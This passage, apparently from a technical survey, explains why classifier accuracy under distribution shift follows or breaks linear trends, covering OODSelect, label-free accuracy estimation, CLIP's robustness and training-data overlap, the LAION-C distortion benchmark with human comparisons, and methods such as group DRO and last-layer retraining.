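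*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains these trends without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right about every image that a weaker one gets right. Then all three are right about 60% of the images, only the better two about 10%, only the best about 10%, and none about 20%. A shift changes the sizes of these groups. If they become 50%, 12%, 12% and 26%, the accuracies become 50%, 62% and 74%, which lie on a line when plotted against the old ones. If the groups instead become 50%, 40%, 0% and 10%, the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.

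Models' accuracies on the original and shifted data fall along a line when weaker models are rarely right where better ones are wrong, and when the shift changes the sizes of the groups of images on which one model is right and another wrong by similar factors. Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the better one wrong on less than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs on less than 5%. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made errors independently, the figure would be 18%. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, no such group shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%, allowing for a margin of less than one percentage point.

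Under these conditions, some line passes within 4.2 points of all three models in the example. With independent errors, a shift of the same size could leave the middle model 16 points away from the line through the other two. This is good evidence that similar errors help produce the trend, but it doesn't explain why the fit is so close. The largest deviation from the probit line on ImageNetV2 is only one point. On CIFAR-10.1, some small groups grow to 2.7 times their old size, so the guarantee is weak, but the line fits just as well. Mania and Sra also don't explain why models make such similar errors.

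### Inverse and curved relations

In the earlier cow and camel example, the background indicated the correct animal in 95% of training pictures and 10% of shifted ones, while the animal's shape did so in 90% of both. A classifier that follows the background in a share b of the pictures where background and shape disagree has 90 + 5b percent ID accuracy and 90 − 80b percent OOD accuracy. Among such classifiers, each additional point of ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy by 16 points.

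Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in real data. They trained ten networks on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed, then retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they also trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other, which widened the range of accuracies.

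An inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the versions with ten passes from all ten networks, the points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues had seen such vertical lines in an earlier large comparison and reported no trade-off. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, using ordinary training methods.

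These results are compatible with the broad trend. Across models with ID accuracies from 50% to 95%, those with higher ID accuracy are usually more accurate under shift too. But a developer normally chooses among a few candidates with almost the same ID accuracy, and the ranking of those candidates can reverse under shift. When it does, picking the candidate with the highest ID accuracy systematically misses the one that is most accurate under shift.

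The relation can also bend. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a majority group made up, for example, 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%. Both groups were equally common in the shifted test set. If a model's accuracies on the two groups are M and m, then

ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m and OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

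Suppose the ID data is 90% majority examples and 10% minority examples, and the OOD data is half of each. A model with 90% majority accuracy and 60% minority accuracy then scores 87% ID and 75% OOD, while one with 95% and 40% scores 89.5% and 67.5%. Choosing between the two models by coin flip would give accuracies on the straight line between them, so the arithmetic doesn't force a curve. But when Liang and colleagues plotted minority against majority accuracy, the points formed a crescent. It became more curved as they strengthened the link between the label and a shortcut, such as an indoor background for cats and an outdoor one for dogs. In part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

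### Searching for images that reverse the trend

A straight upward trend on a whole test set may also hide groups of images with the opposite trend. Kaplun and co-authors had already found one such group, CIFAR-10-Neg. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups.

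They start by training between 710 and 4,200 models on the same source data. They record each model's ID accuracy and build a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD image, containing a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong. The aim is to find S images for which the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on those images is as low as possible. Trying every subset would take too long, so they give each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and gradually adjust the weights to minimise

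correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ (S − Σ s_j)².

The last term keeps the total weight close to S. They use 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the correlations they report.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
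| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS (photographs and art to sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) |

Within these limits the correlation can be much stronger. It was −0.83 for 50,000 X-rays and −0.96 for 25,000 comments. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures tend to show bobcats centred and in daylight.

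A search designed to find negative correlations could produce spurious ones among the models it uses, because any large test set contains images that a few weak models happened to get right, and the search would collect them. Such accidents wouldn't recur in models held out of the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the whole set, so taking a subset is not enough to reverse it. The held-out models do include close relatives of those used in the search, such as two sizes of ResNet. When Salaudeen and colleagues assigned each family of designs entirely to the search or to the held-out group, the inverse correlation weakened but their conclusion held. If better models were right about everything that weaker ones get right, as in the simple case of Mania and Sra, no subset could show an inverse trend.

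A strong correlation can reflect a small effect, however, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope. Suppose accuracy on a full test set rises from 70% for the weakest model to 80% for the best. If it rises by 50 points on 23% of the images, it must fall by about 2 points on the rest. Removing the images on which better models gain most can therefore produce a negative correlation on the remaining 77%, even if all the models are about equally accurate there.

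The cause of the reversal is also less certain than its existence. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts, but wrong labels could have the same effect. In a task with two labels, a model's answer on a mislabelled image is marked correct only if it is actually wrong, so better models score lower on such images. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the images that models misclassified most often and found correlations near zero in most cases, but the correlation was −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays, so the check is inconclusive. Models that learned by matching images with text provide better evidence. They were tested without being trained on the source datasets, and those with higher ID accuracy also did better on the selected images, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. Wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores here too, unless the models' original training data included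 these public datasets.

The evidence that the subsets are meaningful groups is weaker. The recorded category "Pleural Other", which covers conditions of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of a selected set of X-rays and 61% of the full set. Selections of different sizes overlap more than chance would predict, which shows that the search is stable. Using language and vision models to describe the selected images gave inconsistent results.

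### When the mix of data sources changes

One response to shortcuts is to choose models by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether worst-group accuracy better predicts accuracy on shifted data for text classifiers trained on two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. In the training data, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other. In the shifted test data, they reversed this ratio but kept the overall frequencies of labels and sources the same.

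Across five training runs on each of three datasets, worst-group accuracy in distribution did not predict worst-group accuracy after the reversal. The latter averaged 83%, 37% and 51% on the three datasets. The size of the shift predicted it much better. When Tan and colleagues varied the ratio in steps from 1:10 to 10:1, the logarithm of the ratio accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation.

Five runs that differ only in their random seed cover too narrow a range of ID accuracy to reveal a trend like the one across Miller and colleagues' thousands of models. But developers do face a similar choice among runs when they train the same model several times. Tan and colleagues recommend measuring in advance how a classifier's accuracy changes with the ratio. To predict accuracy from these measurements, developers also need to know the new ratio, which requires target labels or a good estimate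 of how common each label is in each source.

### Scores and rankings

Predicting which of two models will be more accurate on shifted data is easier than predicting how accurate each will be. If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, the ranking stays the same, whatever the slope or shape of the relationship. On ImageNetV2, for instance, the ranking barely changed although scores fell sharply.

Salaudeen and Hardt tested how far model rankings carry over to different data with ImageNot (2024), a dataset of the same scale as ImageNet but deliberately very different in other respects. They trained well-known network designs from the history of ImageNet on it. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, both when trained from scratch and when fine-tuned, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar amount. Hardt's 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*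 likewise treats rankings as the part of a benchmark result most likely to carry over to other data, while absolute accuracies often don't.

ImageNot supports a claim about network designs, because each network was trained on the new data before being evaluated on the new test set. When a hospital installs a classifier that is already trained, the classifier keeps any shortcuts it learned elsewhere. The results on Camelyon17 show that its rank among classifiers can then change along with its score.

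Some researchers try to rank versions of a model without any target data. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, saved a network at many points during training on CIFAR-10. For each version, they linked source images with similar internal features and measured the complexity of the resulting graph. Versions with simpler graphs tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between complexity and accuracy. Much simpler measures did as well or better, including the average size of the features, at −0.91. Accuracy tends to improve during training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the same period would correlate with it. Hazratian and Zia intend their score only for comparing versions from one training run, not for predicting accuracy.

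### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Fitting a line between ID and OOD accuracy requires labelled target data. With only unlabelled target inputs, developers can estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer. *ALSA* (2025) describes several such methods. The simplest uses average confidence on the target as the accuracy estimate. This works if the classifier is calibrated on the target, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Under shift, confidence often stays high while accuracy falls.

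Guillory (2021), in *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed estimating a classifier's accuracy on the target data from the change in its average confidence. If a classifier is 92% accurate on the source data and its confidence drops 10 points, from 95% on the source to 85% on the target, its estimated target accuracy is 82%. Guillory found this more reliable than common measures of the distance between two distributions.

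Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and co-authors introduced in 2022, starts from held-out source data with labels. Developers choose a threshold t so that

share of source inputs with confidence above t = source accuracy.

The estimated target accuracy is then the share of target inputs with confidence above the same threshold t. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 source pictures correctly, and 920 of its answers have confidence above 0.65, so t is 0.65. If the classifier's confidence is above 0.65 on 780 of 1,000 target pictures, the estimate is 78%.

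The method's estimate is correct when the number of wrong answers above the threshold t equals the number of right answers below it. The threshold is chosen so that this holds on the source data, but it may not hold on the target data. If 120 of the 780 answers above t are wrong and 50 of the 220 below it are right, the method estimates 78% accuracy when the true figure is 71%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the method as a heuristic that has consistently been among the best in comparisons, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which could help when a classifier is more confident about some classes than others and the mix of classes changes.

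Another approach, introduced by Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. On shifts where source and target accuracies follow a line, the agreement rates also follow a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore train several networks, measure each pair's agreement on source and target inputs, and fit a line to those rates on the probit scale. They then use its slope and intercept to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. For example, if the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.3, a network with 95% accuracy on the source has an estimated accuracy of 88% on the target.

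It is only partly clear why the two lines should match. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) found the same phenomenon in linear classifiers, so it isn't peculiar to deep networks. Earlier theory used agreement directly as an estimate of accuracy and required the networks to be jointly calibrated within each class. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting OOD performance, found that this condition failed badly on two shifted datasets. Agreement still had rank correlations with accuracy of 0.926 and 0.979, with the higher correlation on the dataset with worse calibration. Agreement is therefore useful for ordering results, but its estimates of accuracy can still be far off.

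Shortcuts can make both approaches fail. Two networks that label animals by the background agree on nearly every picture, and both may be confident, even if only 10% of backgrounds match the animal. Liang and colleagues found that agreement-based estimates were systematically too high when the training data contained shortcuts. Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments showed that estimates that are too high are common more generally.

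No refinement can remove this weakness for every shift. The impossibility results for training used two opposite labellings of the same target inputs, and the same construction applies to estimation. A classifier that is 90% accurate under one labelling is 10% accurate under the other, so a single estimate must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points under one of them.

Garg and co-authors showed that, in general, estimating a classifier's accuracy on target data is as hard as finding the best classifier for that data. If a method could estimate accuracy for every classifier without target labels, developers could change a classifier's answer for one group of target inputs and check whether the estimate rose. Repeating this for every group would reveal the labels. Any method that succeeds without target labels must therefore rely on an assumption about the shift, such as covariate shift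 with overlapping support, or a stable relation between confidence and accuracy.

A small labelled sample of target inputs avoids the problem. A classifier's accuracy on 200 randomly chosen, correctly labelled target inputs is within 9.6 percentage points of its accuracy on the whole target distribution, with 95% confidence, by the same formula used for an ordinary test set. This holds whatever the shift.

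## Broader training data and unfamiliar image distortions

A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to particular training data. Sketches are new to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but not to one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which include many sketches. If the second network does better on a test made of sketches, it may have learned to recognise objects in any style, or it may do better only because it was trained on sketches.

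### How CLIP matches pictures to text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made this a pressing question, because it kept much more of its accuracy on new kinds of pictures than earlier classifiers did. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both on 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. For each picture, the networks have to find the text that came with it among 32,768 candidates. If s_ij is the similarity between the numbers for picture i and text j, the probability that text j belongs to picture i is

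exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ),

where τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Training raises this probability for the true pairs. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, because each true pair competes with mismatched ones.

To use CLIP as a classifier, developers write a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose text best matches the image. If the only classes are "dog" and "cat", with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, and τ is 0.01, "dog" gets a probability of 99.3%. The method is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples from the benchmark.

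In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI reported that the model closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it. For example, if an ordinary network scores 76% on ImageNet and 36% on sketches, a CLIP model that closed three quarters of the gap would score 76% and 66%. The improvement was smaller on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points and CLIP loses 6. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that ImageNetV2 was the only natural shift on which CLIP models were no more accurate than comparable standard networks. On the shifts in that benchmark that were not natural, CLIP generally did not improve robustness.

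Radford and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 percentage points but did not improve average accuracy across seven shifted datasets. OpenAI compares this to a student passing an exam by studying past papers. Some of the gain may come from learning ImageNet's labelling conventions.

CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy test on which people score 99.75%, apparently because its training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, warned that training on a huge and varied collection avoids the problem of distribution shift only as long as new data is effectively in-distribution.

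### Which part of the training mattered

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the texts that name the classes, and the contrastive loss. The number of images was an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had found that changing it leaves effective robustness (OOD accuracy above the usual trend) the same.

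To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their class labels. For a given ImageNet accuracy, both models had roughly the same accuracy under shift, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting the CLIP training from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

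Researchers then kept a varied set of images but discarded most of the text. They used YFCC-15M, which contains 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, to match altered copies of the same picture, and then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and text.

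The other two candidates, prompt wording and contrastive training, didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Across more than a hundred ways of wording the class names, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, much as it would if random guesses replaced some of the model's predictions. Three contrastive methods that use no text gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. The experiments support this well, but they don't identify which property of the distribution matters, and they used models much less accurate than OpenAI's.

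Later work disputes that the other factors matter so little. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) compared contrastive training with ordinary classification, for which they got labels by searching the captions for class names. The ordinary classifiers were sometimes more robust when trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, but always less robust when trained on YFCC. The rules for matching captions to classes also affected robustness. So the effect of the loss depends on the data and on how developers turn text into labels, which a comparison on one dataset can miss.

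Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, also questioned whether robustness requires web-scale data. They trained a ResNet-50 with ordinary labels on 2.4 million images and found it about as accurate under shift as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. The task had only 100 classes, and the images, drawn from four sources including LAION and YFCC, were chosen to fit those classes. The result is compatible with the view that the choice of images matters most, and suggests that a well-chosen training set can be far smaller.

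*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models lose some of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but stay more robust than networks trained on ImageNet from the start.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

If the choice of training images explains CLIP's robustness, the reason may be that they include the test images or similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-copies of images from ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings, and ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled about 69% of the duplicated drawings, but only 35% of those with no similar picture in the training data.

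They then removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. They started with 200 million pictures from the ImageNet training set and LAION, after removing LAION's many duplicates. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and removed every web picture that was more similar than that. For instance, if the closest ImageNet picture to a drawing of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every web picture above 0.6. The remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

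| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. CLIP scored about 36 points above that before the near-copies were removed and 31 points above it afterwards, so the near-copies explain only a small part of its advantage.

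But the method removed particular pictures, not the whole style. If the test contained a drawing of a dog, it removed similar drawings of dogs from the training data but could leave drawings of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that CLIP might combine what it learned from the remaining drawings with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

The same group tested this in a 2024 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the pictures that remained after the most thorough removal in 2023 were renditions. The corresponding figure for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%.

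They used these classifiers to assemble 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets, then trained CLIP models on three collections of equal size.

| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
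| Random sample of the web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The sorting also discarded many ambiguous pictures, such as collages. Their absence can't be the main cause of the drop, because the mixed collection also lacked them and did well. The loss was about as large with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger collections, but they had no clean data at that scale to test this.

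Training on photographs did help the model recognize renditions, though much less efficiently than training on renditions did. The model trained on photographs was also as robust as other web-trained models on ImageNetV2 and two other sets of unusual photographs, so CLIP's robustness to new photographs doesn't depend on having trained on art. It is still unclear whether that robustness comes from features that work in unfamiliar photographs or from the web's many photographs with odd angles and cluttered rooms, because nobody has removed those photographs from the training data in the same way.

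A user who needs a model to recognise sketches has little reason to care why it can. Adding sketches to the training data moves the source closer to the target, which is a good way to improve accuracy. But a high score on ImageNet-Sketch is then no longer good evidence of how the model will handle styles that are missing from the web.

### LAION-C and its six distortions

The same problem affects ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of robustness to damaged pictures after Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019. It applies five strengths of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as compression to ImageNet's validation images. These distortions were new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs. But people often upload blurred, grainy and badly compressed pictures, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found examples in LAION by searching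 for the names of the distortions.

They replaced these distortions with six that are very unlikely to occur on the web, again at five strengths.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | From weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Random regions slide sideways and the colours separate | 4 to 20 regions |
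| Vertical lines | Short coloured lines replace the picture | 224 to 60 columns of lines |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover it | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Patches of other pictures cover it | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become lighter or darker | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 levels |

At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and tool, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. They chose 273 pictures per class, excluding any that contained an object from another of the 16 classes. Applying every combination of distortion and strength to these pictures produces about 131,000 test images.

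To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues compared the features a network computes from LAION, ImageNet-C and LAION-C. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION was about 70 from LAION-C and 40 from ImageNet-C. This is only rough evidence, since severe damage can produce unusual features whether or not similar pictures occur in the training data. Some models also had some experience with partly hidden pictures. The EVA networks, which did best, learned partly by filling in hidden patches, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain their success with shapes and stickers.

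The researchers tested 58 vision models on the images, and the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of them. For comparison, 19 students did the task in a laboratory. Each sat in a darkened cabin with their chin on a rest, looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. After a warm-up with other distortions, each student classified 600 pictures, giving 11,400 answers in all. Students earned small bonuses for high accuracy.

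The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| EVA-02 | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
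| EVA-G | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% | 47.0% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

The best model's average is 12 points above the best human figure of 55.2% and 20 points above the average person's. Nearly all of that lead comes from shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions, EVA-02 and the best people are about even, averaging 63.3% and 64.0%. Each person saw only two distortions, so the best human figure combines the best results of different people. Each of those results also has a margin of error of up to six points, because each person saw only about 300 pictures per distortion.

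Li and colleagues interpret the results as a historic change, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating people. The scores fit that description, but it is less clear that the models are better than people at recognising hidden objects. LAION-C distorts ordinary ImageNet photographs, where objects usually appear in their normal settings, so a model could guess "boat" from water visible between the stickers. Li and colleagues think some models probably use such clues. These clues would stop helping if the backgrounds changed too.

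The distorted images contain more useful information than any person or model used without training on such images. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based network on 336,000 distorted images, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. LAION-C will therefore stop being a test of unfamiliar distortions if developers start training on them.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

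Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so p_e is 68%.

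| Pictures that both get wrong | Pictures on which they agree | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |

On LAION-C, error consistency (κ) between models and people was low, at no more than about 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use different strategies from people. The figures alone don't fully establish this, because a large difference in accuracy also lowers κ. For example, EVA-G classified 97.2% of checkerboard pictures correctly, and the average person 53.1%. Even if a person with that average accuracy also failed on every picture that EVA-G got wrong, κ would be only 0.06. The data also can't show how consistent people are with each other, because only one person classified each picture.

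In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) supply that missing comparison. They used older laboratory data in which four people classified pictures under each of 65 conditions, including blur and low contrast. They grouped the conditions by how much they reduced human accuracy and excluded those that reduced people to guessing. People's errors matched other people's errors more closely than any model's did. Models trained on both pictures and text were most consistently the closest to people. This is better evidence of a real difference in how people and models recognise objects, because it compares models with people and accounts for difficulty.

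### Why people did better on ImageNetV2

People kept their accuracy on ImageNetV2 while networks lost theirs, yet models beat people on LAION-C. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | ImageNetV2 (2020) | LAION-C (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Ordinary photographs | Artificially distorted photographs |
| Classes | 1,000 | 16 |
| People | Five, after long training | 19 students, after a short warm-up |
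| Time per picture | No limit, median 26 seconds | 2.5 seconds to look, 2 to answer |
| Help | A labelling guide and example pictures | Examples |
| Correct answers | Any label the reviewers accepted | One label, with ambiguous pictures removed |
| Models | Networks available by 2020 | Includes much newer web-trained networks |
| Main comparison | Change in accuracy between two test sets | Accuracy on distorted pictures |

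People had as much time as they needed in the ImageNetV2 experiment. In the LAION-C experiment, they had 2.5 seconds and sat at a fixed distance from the screen, so they couldn't lean back from a mosaic or take longer to work out what the stickers covered. They might well do better on LAION-C under the ImageNetV2 conditions, though extra time may not help much when more than 90% of an object is hidden.

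The models also improved between the two experiments. ResNet-50, a typical network in the earlier study, scores far below people on LAION-C, as one would expect from that study. But better models can't be the whole explanation, because the best network of 2020 had already trained on a billion pictures and still lost 5.9 points on ImageNetV2.

Li and colleagues report no human accuracy on undistorted pictures, so we can't tell from their data how many points people lost. A model can score higher than people on distorted pictures and still lose more accuracy when the photographs change slightly. The results don't contradict each other, and neither supports a general claim that people or models are more robust. Testing current models and trained people on both sets, with the same time limits and labels, would give much stronger evidence.

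### Models of 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their LAION-C scores are weak evidence about current language models. No published study seems to compare the models of 2026 with people on that benchmark. A related paper, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), compares models trained to reason at length before answering with the models they were built from. Both kinds were about equally robust to ordinary image distortions, so training a model to reason doesn't seem to help much with them.

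People and current models still differ on at least one other visual task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares people with models up to GPT-5.5 on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. Models that were more accurate on this task did not give more human-like answers.

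## Training and adaptation methods

Developers often can't collect broader data, so researchers have looked for better ways to use the data available. Some methods change what a network learns during training, and others adjust a trained network, sometimes after it is in use.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group DRO minimises the average loss on whichever group has the highest average loss. Developers must label the groups in the training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. The method assumes that the target distribution is a mixture of the same groups in unknown proportions.

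The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it draws a training example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1 again. It then updates the network on that example, scaling the update by the group's weight. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each, η is 0.1, and the algorithm draws one example from each group, with losses of 2 and 0.2. The weights become about 0.54 and 0.46, so the network now learns more from the group with the higher loss.

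Like importance weighting, group DRO loses its effect when a large network fits every training example. With the usual settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on the CelebA portraits. Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large parameter values a thousand times more strongly than usual, so that the network could no longer fit every example. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, so the gain required both group DRO and the stronger penalty.

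A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling gives each group a fixed weight, so it doesn't adjust for some groups being harder to learn than others. However, group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%.

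### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer turns its features into a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this layer causes much of a network's reliance on shortcuts. They trained a network normally on Waterbirds and got 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

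Last-layer retraining trains a network as usual, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common. This assumes that the remaining layers already compute features that also work on the target distribution. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
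| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

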